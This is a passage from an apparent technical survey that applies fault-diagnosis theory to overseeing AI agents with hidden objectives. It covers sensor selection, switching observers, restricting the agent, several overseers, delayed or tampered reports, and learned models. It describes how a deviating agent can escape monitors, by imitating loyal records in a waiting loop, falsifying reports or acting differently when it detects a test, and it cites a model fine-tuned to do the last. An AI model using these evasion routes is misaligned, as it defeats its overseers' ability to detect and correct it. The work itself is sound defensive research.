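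The result depends on the order of removal. In the running example, trying to remove copy first leads to {write, log}, while trying it last leads to {copy}. The difference in size can be much larger. Suppose an agent has 20 possible events and 19 hidden plans, and each plan uses event a and a different one of the other events. A loyal agent uses none of these events. A sensor for event a alone detects every plan, but if the designer removes that sensor first, the other 19 all have to stay.

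Finding the smallest set is NP-complete, as Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved. The problem is in NP because the verifier can check any proposed set in polynomial time. For hardness, Cassez and Tripakis give a short proof based on *cliques*, groups of vertices in a graph in which every two are joined by an edge. Deciding whether a graph has a clique of n vertices is a standard NP-complete problem. Their construction, described here in terms of an agent, turns any graph into a sensor problem:

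1. Each vertex of the graph becomes an event.
2. For every two vertices that are *not* joined, there is a deviating run that consists of h, then the two corresponding events, then nothing visible.
3. A loyal agent produces no visible events at all.

The overseer detects such a run exactly when at least one of its two events has a sensor. Two events can therefore both lack sensors only if their vertices are joined by an edge, so the vertices of all the events without sensors must form a clique. The overseer can leave n events without sensors exactly when the graph has a clique of n vertices.

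Choosing sensors is difficult because one sensor can cover several hidden plans, so the best place for each depends on where the others are. Suppose there are five events, and the hidden plans use a and b, b and c, c and d, d and e, or e and a. A sensor on one event covers the two plans that use it, so two sensors cover at most four plans and the overseer needs three, for example on a, c and d. With 40 events, there are about 1.1 trillion sets of events to choose from.

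The problem is still NP-complete when events can share a signal and the goal is to minimise the number of distinct signals. Cassez and Tripakis prove this by a reduction from graph colouring, in which events that correspond to joined vertices need different signals, just as the vertices need different colours.

Sensors can also differ in cost. *Approximating the Minimal Sensor Selection for Supervisory Control* (Rohloff, Khuller and Kortsarz, 2005) studies which sensors a supervisor needs to enforce a specification. In its example, the sensors α, β, γ and λ cost 7, 4, 5 and 2, and the supervisor needs either α or any two of the others. The smallest sufficient set is {α}, which costs 7, but the cheapest is {β, λ}, which costs 6.

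Choosing which sensors to buy is equivalent to cutting a graph with coloured edges. Each event is a colour, and buying its sensor removes every edge of that colour. The designer must remove enough colours to leave no path from a start node to a target node. Without colours, this is the ordinary minimum cut problem, which has polynomial-time algorithms.

The verifier for diagnosability has a similar structure. If an event has no sensor, either twin can take it alone. Adding the sensor removes all such moves at once. The designer needs enough sensors to break every cycle in which a deviating twin can keep moving alongside a normal one.

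Rohloff and colleagues also show that, under standard complexity assumptions, no polynomial-time algorithm is likely to find good approximate solutions to their problem in general. That result concerns supervisory control, so it does not show how well a fast algorithm could approximate the smallest set for diagnosis. They also translate their problem into integer programming, for which solvers exist.

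The deadline also affects which sensors to choose. In the running example, an overseer who has to detect the switch within two events needs the copy sensor, while one who can wait for a third event can use the write and log sensors instead. Cassez and Tripakis describe a system in which a two-step deadline requires two sensors but a three-step deadline requires only one.

In *Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems*, Cassez (2010) proves that finding the smallest set is PSPACE-complete for timed automata. Checking a single given set is already PSPACE-complete, so finding the smallest one is in the same complexity class.

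### Switching sensors on and off

A sensor may be useful only at certain moments. In a small example from Cassez and Tripakis, a faulty system produces a and then b, a correct one produces b and then a, and both are silent afterwards. An observer with fixed sensors needs both. A *dynamic observer* can start with only the sensor for a, then switch to the sensor for b when a occurs. It then sees b only if the fault has occurred, because a correct system has already produced b. This observer has one sensor on at a time instead of two, so it uses half as much energy.

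A dynamic observer is an automaton in which each state specifies a set of events to watch. It changes state only when one of those events occurs, so an observer that stops watching all events can never start watching any again.

To check a given dynamic observer, the designer combines it with the model of the agent to form a model whose states are pairs of an agent state and an observer state. Each event keeps its name if the observer is watching for it at that moment and becomes unobservable otherwise. The ordinary diagnosability test on the combined model then determines in polynomial time whether the agent is diagnosable with that observer.

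The running example can also use a dynamic observer. If no copy sensor is available, the overseer can watch for read, then for write and log until one occurs. If write occurs, the overseer goes back to watching for read. If log occurs, the agent has deviated.

*Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* rates an observer by the worst-case long-run average number of sensors switched on per step. A polynomial-time algorithm computes this number by finding the cycle with the highest average in the combined model. Under the schedule above, a loyal round has one step with two sensors on and two steps with one, so the average is 4/3. The overseer could lower it further by checking the order of write and log only in every tenth round and just counting reads in the others.

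| Schedule | Average number of sensors on | Certain by |
|---|---|---|
| write and log always on | 2 | third event after h |
| order checked every round | 4/3 | third event after h |
| order checked every tenth round | 31/30 | 39th event after h |
| copy always on | 1 | second event after h |

Checking only some rounds works here because the agent, once it has switched, copies a file in every round. In the waiting variant, where the first copy counts as the deviation, an agent that copies a file in an unchecked round and uses the waiting loop in every checked round is never caught. Checking every round catches it at the next log. The test on the combined model reveals this weakness because it covers every run of the agent, including those in which it copies files only in unchecked rounds.

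*Fault Diagnosis with Dynamic Observers* also shows how to find all the dynamic observers that detect a fault within a given number of steps k. It treats the problem as a game between two players:

1. Player 1 chooses a set of events to watch.
2. Player 2 moves two copies of the system, of which only one may contain the fault, by the rules of the verifier. Only the watched events count as visible.
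3. After each watched event, Player 1 chooses again.

Player 1 sees only the watched events. Player 2 wins by reaching a position where one copy is k steps past its fault and the other has had no fault, because Player 1's observations would then fit both. Player 2 sees every choice Player 1 makes, so a sensor schedule that wins for Player 1 works even if the agent knows which sensors are on.

If Player 1 can win, the solution is a *most permissive observer*. For each possible history, it lists every set of events that is safe to watch next. An observer meets the deadline if and only if it always chooses from this list.

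The game has up to |X|² · (k + 2) · (1 + 2ᵐ) positions, where m is the number of events that could have sensors. For the running example with k = 3, that is 49 × 5 × 17 = 4,165. Because Player 1 sees only part of the play, solving the game can take time exponential in the number of positions. The total time is therefore exponential in the size of the model and in k, and doubly exponential in m.

Finding the dynamic observer with the lowest average cost also takes doubly exponential time. It requires a second game on the most permissive observer, in which one player tries to lower the average cost and the other to raise it. The paper suggests reducing the computation by keeping only the minimal sets in each list, since adding sensors to a safe choice leaves it safe. It leaves open how to compute all suitable observers when there is no fixed deadline.

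In *A General Approach for Solving Dynamic Sensor Activation Problems*, Yin and Lafortune generalise the most permissive observer to a class of properties that includes detection within K steps, predictability and opacity.

A clock can reduce the number of sensors further. In an example by Cassez, event a is followed by b or c in the faulty runs. Without a clock, the observer has to watch for both b and c after a. With a clock, it can watch only for b if a came within the first two time units, and only for c otherwise, so it never needs more than one sensor at a time.

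### Acting on the agent

If the full sensor set is not enough for detection, the overseer may still be able to change what the agent can do. In *active diagnosis*, which Sampath and co-authors introduced in 1998, a controller observes the system and forbids some of its events so that every fault eventually shows.

In *Optimal Constructions for Active Diagnosis* (2015), Haar, Haddad and colleagues require that the controller never halt the system, and that no endless record remain that both a faulty and a correct run could have produced. In their example, a correct system produces a's and b's in any order. After a fault, the system can produce any number of b's, but after its first a it produces only c's. The system is not diagnosable, because a faulty system can produce b forever, as a correct one can. If the controller forbids b after n b's in a row, the system has to produce an a, and if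 it is faulty, a c follows. The controller thus detects every fault within n + 2 observations.

For an overseer, *b* could represent postponing a task, and *a* could represent delivering it. A deviating agent can postpone the delivery that would expose it, and a limit on postponements removes that option. A stricter limit speeds up detection but also restricts loyal agents more.

Restriction cannot make the switch in the waiting variant diagnosable. The controller's decisions depend only on the record, and an agent in the waiting loop produces the same record as a loyal one, so any rule that lets the loyal agent keep working also lets the waiting agent continue.

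Deciding whether a suitable controller exists is EXPTIME-complete, so no algorithm can always do it in polynomial time. Haar and colleagues build a controller whose number of states grows exponentially with the size of the system, whereas the 1998 method could need doubly exponentially many. They also show that the fastest possible detection can require much more memory. In one family of systems, whose size grows in proportion to n, a controller with the shortest possible delay needs at least n! states, or 3,628,800 for n = 10. If the delay may be up to twice as long, exponentially many states are always enough. Their method can also take a chosen delay d and produce a controller that detects faults within 2d + 1 observations and forbids no more than any controller with delay d does.

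Other work gives the controller additional powers. In *Active Diagnosis with Observable Quiescence*, Böhm, Haar and colleagues let it observe that the system has gone quiet and use that as evidence. *Active Fault Isolation for Discrete Event Systems* (2023) lets the controller force physically possible events after a fault has been detected, to find out which type of fault it was. An overseer could do the same after an alarm, giving the agent inputs to which its response would differ depending on its hidden objective. Forcing events could also help with the waiting variant, but only if some input draws a response from a loyal agent that a deviating agent cannot imitate.

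For an agent made of several modules, one controller for the whole system has to deal with every joint state. Hu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Active Prognosis and Diagnosis of Modular Discrete-Event Systems*, instead give each module its own supervisor, and report that no earlier work had addressed active diagnosis for modular systems. Their method uses *normality*. A set K of runs that contains the beginnings of all its members is normal if

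P⁻¹(P(K)) ∩ L(G) = K.

A set of runs K is normal if no run in K produces the same record as a run outside it. The record alone then determines whether a run is allowed. The union of normal sets is normal, and Hu and colleagues use this to help show that there is a largest set of runs that is both normal and diagnosable. A supervisor can aim for this set to forbid as little as possible.

Supervisors computed from the individual modules do not always make the whole system diagnosable, because diagnosability depends on how the modules behave together. Hu and colleagues give conditions under which they do. When these hold, the designer does not have to model all the joint states. The method assumes that an event visible in one module is visible in every module that shares it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so suitable supervisors may exist for a system that does not meet them.

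### Detecting a deviation without revealing something else

A log that exposes an agent's hidden objective may also disclose information that its readers should not have. Showing more events tends to make the objective easier to detect but the other information harder to keep secret. A single log can serve both purposes only if it shows enough events to reveal the objective and few enough to protect that information.

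Suppose the client of the file-handling agent wants to keep outsiders from learning that the agent has completed any normal rounds, because that would reveal that the client is in business. Ten of the 16 sensor sets detect the switch, but only {copy} also keeps this secret. With {copy}, an outsider who reads the record sees only copies, and an agent that switched at the start could have produced any number of them without completing a normal round. With {write, log}, a write followed by a log at the start of the record proves that the agent has completed one. Adding any other sensor to {copy} can also reveal a normal round. For example, two reads with no copy between them are possible only if a normal round has taken place.

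If no copy sensor is available, the overseer can keep the full write and log record private and send outsiders only the alarm. From the alarm, they can learn that the agent has deviated, but not whether it completed any normal rounds first. Secrecy therefore depends on who receives each report as well as what the sensors record. The masks described earlier, which withhold reports to protect a secret, can also be applied to the channel to outsiders.

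Sometimes the overseer needs to keep a deviation secret from outsiders, for instance when a company wants to discover a compromised agent before its competitors do. Since the same record cannot both expose every deviation and hide them all, the overseer and the outsider need different records. In the running example, the overseer could see copy while the outsider sees only read and write. The editing function that Duan and colleagues study also allows this separation, as long as it changes only the outsider's reports. If the overseer's reports also pass through it, it can hide the deviation from the overseer too.

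### A design procedure

These results suggest the following order of work for an overseer who has a finite model of the agent:

1. Define the deviation, either as the change of objective or as the first harmful act, and set a deadline in agent events.
2. List every event that could have a sensor, with its cost and everyone who would receive its reports. Leave out sensors that the agent can switch off or falsify, unless the model includes that possibility.
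3. Run the verifier with all the listed sensors on, and compute the exact delay. If the test fails or the delay is too long, no selection or switching schedule will help. Look for new sensors, restrict the agent, find inputs that separate the two kinds of behaviour, or accept a probabilistic guarantee.
4. Remove sensors one at a time, starting with the most expensive or the most intrusive, and put a sensor back if the overseer can no longer meet the deadline without it. Repeat with other orders and keep the cheapest result. If there are only a few candidate sensors, test every set.
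5. If running the sensors is expensive, design a switching schedule and test it on the combined model of agent and observer. Assume that the agent knows the schedule.
6. For each person or system that receives any reports, including alarms, test whether what must stay secret is opaque to them. If it is not, send them less, or go back to step 4 and remove the sensors that reveal the secret first.
7. After any change to the agent, its permissions or the routing of its reports, repeat the tests, because a new action can give a deviating run a clean match that it did not have before.

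## Several overseers, late reports and corrupted reports

A file server, a backup service and a network gateway may each keep their own record of what an agent does, and the links that carry their reports may delay, drop or change them. Any of these imperfections can hide a deviation, even if the records together contain everything an overseer needs to detect it.

Suppose one overseer of the running example sees only write events and another sees only log events. Both cycles contain one write and one log per round, so each overseer sees the same endless series whether or not the agent has switched, and neither can ever detect the switch. An overseer with a single record of both events in their true order can detect it at the third event after h, when a log arrives with no write before it.

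### When one overseer has to find out alone

If the overseers do not communicate, at least one of them has to become certain from its own observations. Let Pᵢ be the projection for overseer i. A system is *codiagnosable* if

there is a number n such that, for every run s that ends with the first deviation and every continuation t with |t| ≥ n, some overseer i has Pᵢ(u) ≠ Pᵢ(st) for every run u without the deviation.

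The overseer that reaches certainty may differ from run to run. The deadline is measured in the agent's events, because overseers with different sensors receive different numbers of observations.

The verifier can test this property with one deviating twin and one normal twin per overseer. Each normal twin has to match the deviating twin only in what its own overseer sees. The system fails the test if the deviating twin can keep moving forever while every normal twin continues to match it in this way. For a seven-state agent, two overseers give at most 7³ = 343 combinations of states, and ten give at most 7¹¹, or about two billion. FAU's *Decentralized Diagnosis*, a manual page for a software library, documents a function for testing codiagnosability.

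### Why silence no longer clears the agent

If a single overseer is guaranteed to detect the error within D steps, it is also guaranteed to be able to certify past loyalty. With several overseers, neither guarantee implies the other. Bollig shows this with three systems in which overseer 1 sees only the signal p₁, overseer 2 sees only p₂, and neither sees the error.

| System | Behaviour | Does some overseer always detect the error? | Can some overseer always certify that there was none? |
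|---|---|---|---|
| First | blank steps, then the error, then either p₁ or p₂, then blanks forever | yes, one step later | no |
| Second | p₁, p₂ or the error in the first step, then blanks forever | no | yes, at once |
| Third | p₁ and p₂ together in the first step, with or without the error, then blanks forever | no | no |

In the first system, an overseer who receives a signal knows that the error has occurred. Before the error, both overseers have seen only blanks. Each has to allow for an earlier error whose signal went to the other, so neither can certify whether an error has occurred. In the second system, a signal proves that there was no error. After an error, each overseer sees a blank and cannot rule out that the other received a signal.

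The proof for a single overseer fails here because each overseer may be unable to rule out a different faulty run. In the first system, the error-free record matches one faulty run for overseer 1 and another for overseer 2. Detection would fail only if the same faulty run matched the record for both overseers.

A coordinator who hears from both overseers without delay can still clear the first system, because if neither has raised an alarm, no error occurred more than one step ago.

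A related requirement is that, after every run, at least one overseer can tell whether the run was legal. *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems* (2021) shows that an algorithm can decide whether this requirement holds for finite automata. If it does, finite-state observers are sufficient, although constructing them probably takes more than polynomial time.

### What a coordinator has to receive

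Suppose the two overseers in the running example now report to a coordinator. What they report determines whether the coordinator can detect the switch. The table shows the position after the run h, read, copy, log.

| What the coordinator receives | Content | Is the switch certain? |
|---|---|---|
| Each overseer's state estimate | {0, 1, 3, 4, 5, 6} and {0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6} | no, and it never will be |
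| Two separate records, collected at the same moment | no writes; one log | yes, but only until the agent writes |
| One merged record in true order | log | yes, permanently |

A coordinator who receives both overseers' estimates can intersect them, since the agent's true state is in both. This sometimes identifies the state. If one overseer has narrowed it down to {1, 4} and the other to {2, 4}, the agent must be in state 4. In the running example, however, the intersection always contains state 0, because the estimates do not preserve how many writes and logs have occurred.

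*Synthesis of Insertion Functions to Enforce Decentralized and Joint Opacity Properties* (2018) considers intruders who combine their estimates in this way, and calls a system *jointly current-state opaque* if no such intersection ever reveals the secret. Wu and Lafortune (2013) characterise joint opacity for observers who combine their estimates at a coordinating node, and give a procedure for testing it. A direct test tracks one estimate per observer in parallel. Two observers of an n-state system can have up to 4ⁿ pairs of estimates, or 16,384 for the running example. As the table shows, pooling the full observations can reveal more than intersecting the estimates. *Joint opacity and opacity against state-estimate-intersection-based intrusion of discrete-event systems* gives separate names to secrecy against each method.

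The coordinator can detect the switch from the separate records only if it collects them between the log and the write. After the write, they contain one write and one log, just as they would after a loyal round. Tripakis (2004), in *Distributed Observation Problems*, gives the simplest case, in which one observer sees only a and the other sees only b, so their records are the same whether the system produced ab or ba.

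Overseers can benefit from pooling their records even when the records have no common order. In another of Tripakis's examples, the system produces abc, ab or bc. Let abc be the deviating run. An overseer who sees only a and b cannot tell abc from ab, and one who sees only b and c cannot tell it from bc. If they pool their records, they can identify abc, because only that run gives the first overseer ab and the second bc.

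### Why unordered records defeat every general test

No algorithm can decide, for every finite automaton, whether separate records are enough to classify every run. According to Tripakis, the original proof used *Post's correspondence problem*. Given a numbered list of word pairs (uᵢ, vᵢ), the problem is to decide whether some sequence of numbers makes the joined u-words spell the same string as the joined v-words. No algorithm can do this for every list. With the pairs (a, ab) and (ba, a), the sequence 1, 2 works because both sides spell aba.

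Suppose an agent repeatedly picks a number i, shows it to the first overseer, and spells out a word to the second, uᵢ if it is loyal and vᵢ if it has deviated. When it finishes, both overseers see an end signal. A loyal run and a deviating run can leave the same two records exactly when the list has a solution. In the example, both runs leave 1, 2 with the first overseer and aba with the second. A merged record would distinguish them, since it would be 1, a, 2, ba for the loyal run and 1, ab, 2, a for the deviating run.

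*Decentralized diagnosability of regular languages is undecidable* (Sengupta and Tripakis, 2002) proves a similar result for detection within a bounded number of steps. The overseers exchange observations while the system runs. Every message arrives, and in the order sent, but it may take arbitrarily long. The problem is undecidable for two or more overseers. For three or more, it remains undecidable even if every beginning of a run also counts as a run, as it does in the automata used here.

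Tripakis proves that the question becomes decidable if, whenever no overseer sees both of two neighbouring events, the system could also have produced them in the opposite order. Separate records then suffice exactly when a merged record would suffice and swapping such events never turns a loyal run into a deviating one. Systems made of independently running components, each with its own overseer, satisfy the assumption. The running example does not, because a loyal agent always writes before it logs.

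The problem remains undecidable in general even when each overseer's message is shortened to a single bit. *Decentralized Decision-Making for Finite-State Systems over Finite Alphabets is Undecidable* (Yin, 2026) considers two overseers who each send one bit to a memoryless coordinator, which combines the bits by a fixed rule. If the coordinator raises the alarm when either bit is 1, it is decidable whether suitable overseers exist. The test takes polynomial time in the number of states but is PSPACE-hard in the number of overseers. If the coordinator raises the alarm only when the bits differ (exclusive-or), the problem is undecidable.

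Under the "either" rule, each overseer can send 1 when it is certain, but under exclusive-or, the meaning of one overseer's bit depends on the other's. Overseer 1 must send the same bit on any two runs that look alike to it. This restricts the bits that overseer 2 can send, which restricts overseer 1 on further runs, and the chain can continue without limit. Yin uses such chains to encode the *Thue word problem*, which asks whether a set of two-way replacement rules can turn one word into another.

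Exclusive-or can still succeed where the "either" rule fails. Suppose a deviating agent produces exactly one of two events, each visible to a different overseer, and a loyal agent produces both or neither. Neither overseer can be certain alone, but if each reports one bit for whether it saw its event, the two bits differ exactly when the agent has deviated.

### Reports that arrive late

A delay that preserves the order of the reports does little harm to detection. In Wang, Baldi and colleagues (2026), in *Fault Diagnosis and Prognosis in Partially-Observed Discrete Event Systems with Delayed Observations*, a report may take up to d events to arrive. After a run s, the overseer may therefore hold any record in the set

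{ P(s′) : s′ is a beginning of s and |s′| ≥ |s| − d }.

The overseer can confuse two runs if their sets have a record in common. In the paper's example, a heating unit's sensors report dust, its fan then fails unseen, and the next event is a report of high temperature. The overseer must detect the failure within three events, and it always does if reports are delayed by at most two events. If the delay can reach three, the overseer may have received only the dust report by the deadline, so it can't rule out that the fan is still working.

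The same calculation works in general. At worst, the overseer has only the record as it stood d events ago. If that record rules out every loyal run, later reports cannot make one possible again. But if a loyal run still fits the record, the overseer may have no other evidence to rule it out. A system is therefore diagnosable within K events under this delay exactly when it is diagnosable within K − d events without the delay.

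Wang and colleagues test the property with a *delay observer*, which adds a delay value to each state in the estimate. It takes about as much computation as an ordinary observer automaton, so the computation can be exponential. Because of the equivalence above, detection can be tested with less computation by using the polynomial-time search for a fixed deadline described earlier, with K − d as the deadline.

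Delays harm prediction more, because a warning may arrive after the event it was meant to announce. In the heating unit, dust makes the fan's failure inevitable, and the fan fails two events later. With a delay of up to two events, the warning may arrive only as the fan fails. Wang and colleagues revise the definition of predictability so that a warning this late still counts. An overseer who needs time to intervene should require an earlier one.

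Delays that reorder reports can make detection impossible. Suppose write reports in the running example may arrive just after the log report that follows them. A loyal agent's reports, sent as write then log, can then reach the overseer as log then write. If this happens in every round from some point on, the record is the same as if the agent had switched at that point, so the deviation is opaque even though every report arrives.

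Time-stamps can restore the order of events. *Distributed Fault Diagnosis in Discrete Event Systems with Transmission Delay Impairments* (Wang, Baldi and colleagues, 2024) studies overseers who exchange time-stamped reports with a bounded delay. In its version of the heating unit, one overseer sees the temperature signal and the other sees the air flow signal. A healthy unit produces the air flow signal first and a faulty one produces the temperature signal first, much like write and log in the running example. Without communication, neither overseer can detect the fault within three events.

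If reports take at most one event to arrive, the temperature overseer detects the fault as soon as it sees its own signal, because an earlier air flow report would already have arrived. If they take up to two, the temperature overseer cannot yet infer the fault from a missing report. The air flow overseer can still detect the fault within three events, because the temperature report has an earlier time-stamp than the first air flow signal.

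Wang and colleagues define a property that lies between codiagnosability and diagnosis from one merged record. Their test uses observer automata and takes exponential time in the worst case, though they describe that case as rare in practice.

### Reports that go missing

If reports can get lost or change on the way, a run s no longer has a single record. Let Φ(s) be the set of records that the overseer might receive after s. The runs compatible with a record α are then

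{ s ∈ L(G) : α ∈ Φ(s) }.

Allowing another kind of channel failure can add runs to this set but never removes any. One lost report can be enough to hide a deviation permanently. Suppose the overseer in the running example receives write and log reports in order, and the agent switches at the start. The record is then log, write, log, write, and so on. A loyal agent produces write, log, write, log, and so on. If its first write report is lost, its record is identical to the deviating agent's from then on.

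The next table assumes that the channel may lose one report of any kind during the whole run, and that the overseer knows this.

| Visible events | Certain by, with a perfect channel | Certain by, if one report may get lost |
|---|---|---|
| write, log | third event after h | never |
| read, write, log | third event after h | seventh event after h |
| copy | second event after h | sixth event after h |
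| read, write, log, copy | second event after h | fourth event after h |

Adding a read sensor to the write and log sensors brings no benefit with a perfect channel, but when the channel can lose events, detection depends on it. A loyal agent always reads between a log and the next write, so it could produce the record "read, log, write" only if two events were lost. The copy sensor also works well despite losses, because no loss can make a loyal agent appear to copy a file. At worst, the overseer misses the first copy and sees the second.

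Yin notes that adding states to a model usually reduces unreliable observation to the ordinary kind, so these cases need no new theory. To allow for at most one lost report, the modeller gives each of the seven states two versions, one for before the loss and one for after it. Each visible event also gets an unobservable version that moves the model from a "before" state to an "after" state. The ordinary verifier can then test the 14-state model. A similar method handles out-of-order reports if the state includes the pending reports and their number is limited.

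### Reports that somebody changes

An agent with access to the channel can choose which reports to falsify. *Opacity of Discrete Event Systems under Sensor Attacks* (Zheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) models an attacker who can replace certain events with any string from a given set. An empty string deletes the report, and a longer one adds fake reports.

In their example, an observer sees a then f on a secret run, and a then c on a harmless one. The attacker may replace c with f. After seeing a then f, an observer who knows about the attack can no longer tell whether the run was secret, while one who doesn't know still concludes that it was, and is wrong if the attacker changed the report. An overseer who doesn't know about the attack can therefore make false accusations.

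When the observer knows which changes are possible, Zheng and colleagues replace each vulnerable transition with a small automaton that produces the possible reports, then apply the ordinary opacity tests to the enlarged model. When the observer does not know, they compare the estimates with and without the attack. Both methods take exponential time to decide whether *every* secret run can pass for a harmless one. Zheng and colleagues describe whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists as an open problem, but ordinary opacity, the special case with no vulnerable events, is already PSPACE-complete.

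Deciding whether at least one secret run can produce the same record as a harmless run still takes only polynomial time. This is the more useful question for an overseer whose agent chooses how to falsify the reports. Suppose the secret runs are those that have continued for n events after a deviation, and the harmless runs are those with no deviation. If no secret run can produce the same record as a harmless run, the overseer detects every deviation within n events, whatever the attacker does within the model.

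### Designing the reporting channel

The safest basis for a guarantee is a channel whose reports the agent cannot suppress, change or forge. Preventing suppression and changes is not enough. In Zheng and colleagues' example, the attacker cannot alter a genuine f, but seeing f proves nothing because a falsified c looks the same. If a channel is fully protected, the overseer can run the ordinary diagnosability test on its events alone. If the test passes, no tampering elsewhere can prevent detection, since the overseer could ignore all the other reports and still become certain. In the running example, it is enough to protect either copy alone or both write and log.

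Reports from different sensors also need a common order. The simplest solution is a single recorder that numbers events as they happen. If each sensor has its own clock, the clocks must be accurate enough to put the events that matter in order. For example, if a write and the following log can be as little as ten milliseconds apart, each clock must be within five milliseconds of the true time. If reports have a known maximum delay, the overseer can wait that long before treating a report as missing.

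Numbering each sensor's reports makes losses visible. A loyal agent whose first write report is lost then produces log 1 followed by write 2, while an agent that switched at the start produces log 1 followed by write 1. With numbering, the overseer who could never detect the switch after one loss can detect it by the seventh event after h. The sensor has to assign the numbers and time-stamps, because an agent that assigned them could hide a gap or reverse the order.

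Duplicate sensors help only if they fail separately. If two sensors each lose 1% of their reports independently, both lose the same report only once in 10,000 times. If they share a network link, one fault can remove both copies. Duplicates protect less against falsification than against loss, because when two reports conflict, the overseer does not know which to believe. With three sensors, the overseer can accept the majority report, which works if one sensor is wrong but not if the agent controls two of them.

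## Applying the results to a learned agent without a known model

Nobody can list the states and transitions of an agent built on a large language model. Its developer has billions of weights, some written instructions and a collection of past runs, and any finite automaton made from these is partly a guess. The overseer can run every test from the earlier sections on that automaton, but whether the results apply to the agent depends on how the automaton's runs relate to the agent's.

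### When a verdict about the model holds for the agent

Let L(R) be the set of runs that the real agent can produce and L(G) the set of runs in the model. Suppose that

- the model contains every real run, so L(R) ⊆ L(G);
- the labels are correct, so a run contains h in the model exactly when the real agent has deviated in it; and
- the overseer sees of each run what the projection P says it sees.

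Suppose the model's language L(G) contains every run of the real agent. If the model is diagnosable within n events, so is the real agent. To prove this, take any real run s that ends with the first deviation h, and any real continuation t of at least n events. Let u be any real run with the same record as st, so that P(u) = P(st). Both st and u are in L(G), and the model is diagnosable, so u must contain h.

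The proof does not use the agent's internal states, so the agent may be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as its runs lie in L(G). The overseer can also run the online monitor on the model G. The monitor never raises a false alarm and detects every deviation within n events.

Diagnosability carries over because it is a condition on all pairs of runs, and a smaller set of runs has fewer pairs. Opacity needs a clean match for each deviating run, and removing runs can remove either the match or the deviating run that had none. It therefore carries over in neither direction, as two examples show:

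- *The model is opaque, but the agent is not.* The modeller of the running example does not know in which order a loyal agent writes and logs, and so allows both. With write and log visible, the model is opaque, because a loyal agent could now produce the hidden cycle's log, write, log, write. The real agent always writes first when loyal, so an overseer who knew this would detect the switch by the third event after h.
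- *The model is not opaque, but the agent is.* The fully observed waiting variant is not opaque, because a copy reveals the switch. A real agent that switches and then never leaves the waiting loop produces only runs that this model contains, and its deviation is opaque.

If the model instead contains *only* real runs, as with the capped queue earlier, a failed diagnosability test carries over.

| The model contains | It passes the diagnosability test | It fails the diagnosability test | It is opaque, or is not |
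|---|---|---|---|
| every real run, perhaps others | the agent is diagnosable | nothing follows | nothing follows |
| only real runs, perhaps not all | nothing follows | the agent is not diagnosable | nothing follows |

Even a model that produces exactly the agent's records can get opacity wrong if its labels are too coarse. Zhang, Yin and Zamani (2018), in *Opacity of nondeterministic transition systems*, give an example with four states in a cycle that emit 1, 2, 1, 2. The system can start in any of them, and one of the two states that emit 1 is secret. An observer who sees 1, 2, 1 cannot tell whether the system started in the secret state. A simpler model merges the two states that emit 1 and marks the merged state as secret. It produces the same signals, but every run that begins with 1 now reveals that the system started in a secret state. Zhang and colleagues define stronger relations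 between a system and its model that preserve opacity. But to show that such a relation holds, the modeller must know the transitions of both the real system and the model.

### Missing runs and invented ones

Suppose a developer builds an automaton from recorded runs of the waiting variant, and in every recorded deviation the agent happened to copy a file straight away. The resulting automaton is the running example, which passes the test with n = 2. The real agent then switches, enters the waiting loop and stays there. In the learned model, a normal record proves that the agent was still loyal two observations ago. This is worse than having no guarantee, because the overseer keeps certifying an agent as loyal long after it has deviated.

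Any model built from past behaviour can miss behaviour the agent has not yet shown. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) presents AgentScope, which turns recorded runs of language-model agents into structured representations and uses them to locate the cause of a failure. It located faults more accurately than earlier methods on two collections of failed runs. This helps explain past failures, but the recordings contain only behaviour that has already occurred. If a behaviour is absent from a thousand independent runs, its true frequency could still be as high as about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. An agent that waits for particular circumstances may not have met them yet.

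Recordings also lack labels, because h does not appear in them. The developer has to get labels either from an assumption about how loyal agents behave or from agents deliberately trained to have a hidden objective.

A modeller can protect against missing runs by allowing more behaviour, but each extra loyal run that makes the model more likely to cover the agent also makes it less likely to pass the test. A language model, for example, can output any text, so the only model of its text that certainly contains every run is one in which both loyal and deviating agents can write anything at any time. That model is opaque whatever the real agent is like.

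A failed test on a permissive model is therefore weak evidence that the real agent can hide. But the verifier returns a specific pair of runs, and the overseer can examine the clean one. If a loyal agent would never produce that run, the modeller can delete it and repeat the test. The final guarantee depends on how well each deletion is justified.

### Agents that recognise a test

Much of the evidence about language models comes from tests that developers run before release. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks what a passed test can establish about a model whose behaviour may depend on whether it is in a test. The model's policy gives the probability of each action, given the interaction so far and a signal z. The signal can be anything that correlates with testing, such as the wording of the instructions. The main theorem has three assumptions:

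1. The evaluator observes only a finite set of interactions.
2. The possible policies include some that depend on z.
3. Two different policies coincide on everything the evaluator observes and differ elsewhere.

Under these assumptions, no behavioural test can tell the two policies apart. The probability of any observed interaction is the product of the probabilities of the evaluator's and the agent's choices, averaged over z. Both policies contribute the same factors, so each test result has the same probability under both.

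This adds probabilities to the earlier argument about two runs with the same projection. The third assumption contains most of the conclusion, so the result's relevance depends on whether real models satisfy it. Santos-Grueiro produced one that does by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, on about 1,500 examples. The model learned to output a label for refusing when its instructions announced an evaluation and a label for complying when they announced deployment. On new prompts it chose correctly every time. When the announcements were reworded without changing their meaning, it chose correctly in only 459 of 2,880 cases (15.9%), and two-thirds of its outputs contained no valid label.

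One objection is that training favours simple policies and would not produce such a switch. Santos-Grueiro replies that ordinary fine-tuning on a small dataset did produce one, but the examples taught the switch directly. The experiment shows that a model can have a conditional policy, but does not show how often training for good behaviour creates one by accident. The switch was also fragile, since it depended on the exact wording of the announcement.

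A simulation in the same paper shows how large the hidden difference can be. An agent has to cross a grid with lava. All the test layouts have guardrails, but only half the deployment layouts do. One agent always avoids the lava, while another takes a risky shortcut when it sees few guardrails. Over 100,000 episodes in each setting, the two agents failed 0.009% and 0.008% of the time in testing, but 0.024% and 48.4% of the time in deployment.

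Santos-Grueiro cites earlier studies in which real models changed their behaviour in response to signs that they were being evaluated.

The theorem applies to testing that stops before deployment. An overseer who keeps watching after deployment also observes the interactions in which the two policies differ. The theorem does not cover whether the overseer will then notice the difference, which is a question of diagnosability.

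Evaluators can also try to make tests harder to distinguish from real tasks. Let T be the setting, test or deployment, with equal odds, and let I(Z; T) be the mutual information between the signal and the setting, measured in nats (units based on the natural logarithm). Santos-Grueiro derives the bound

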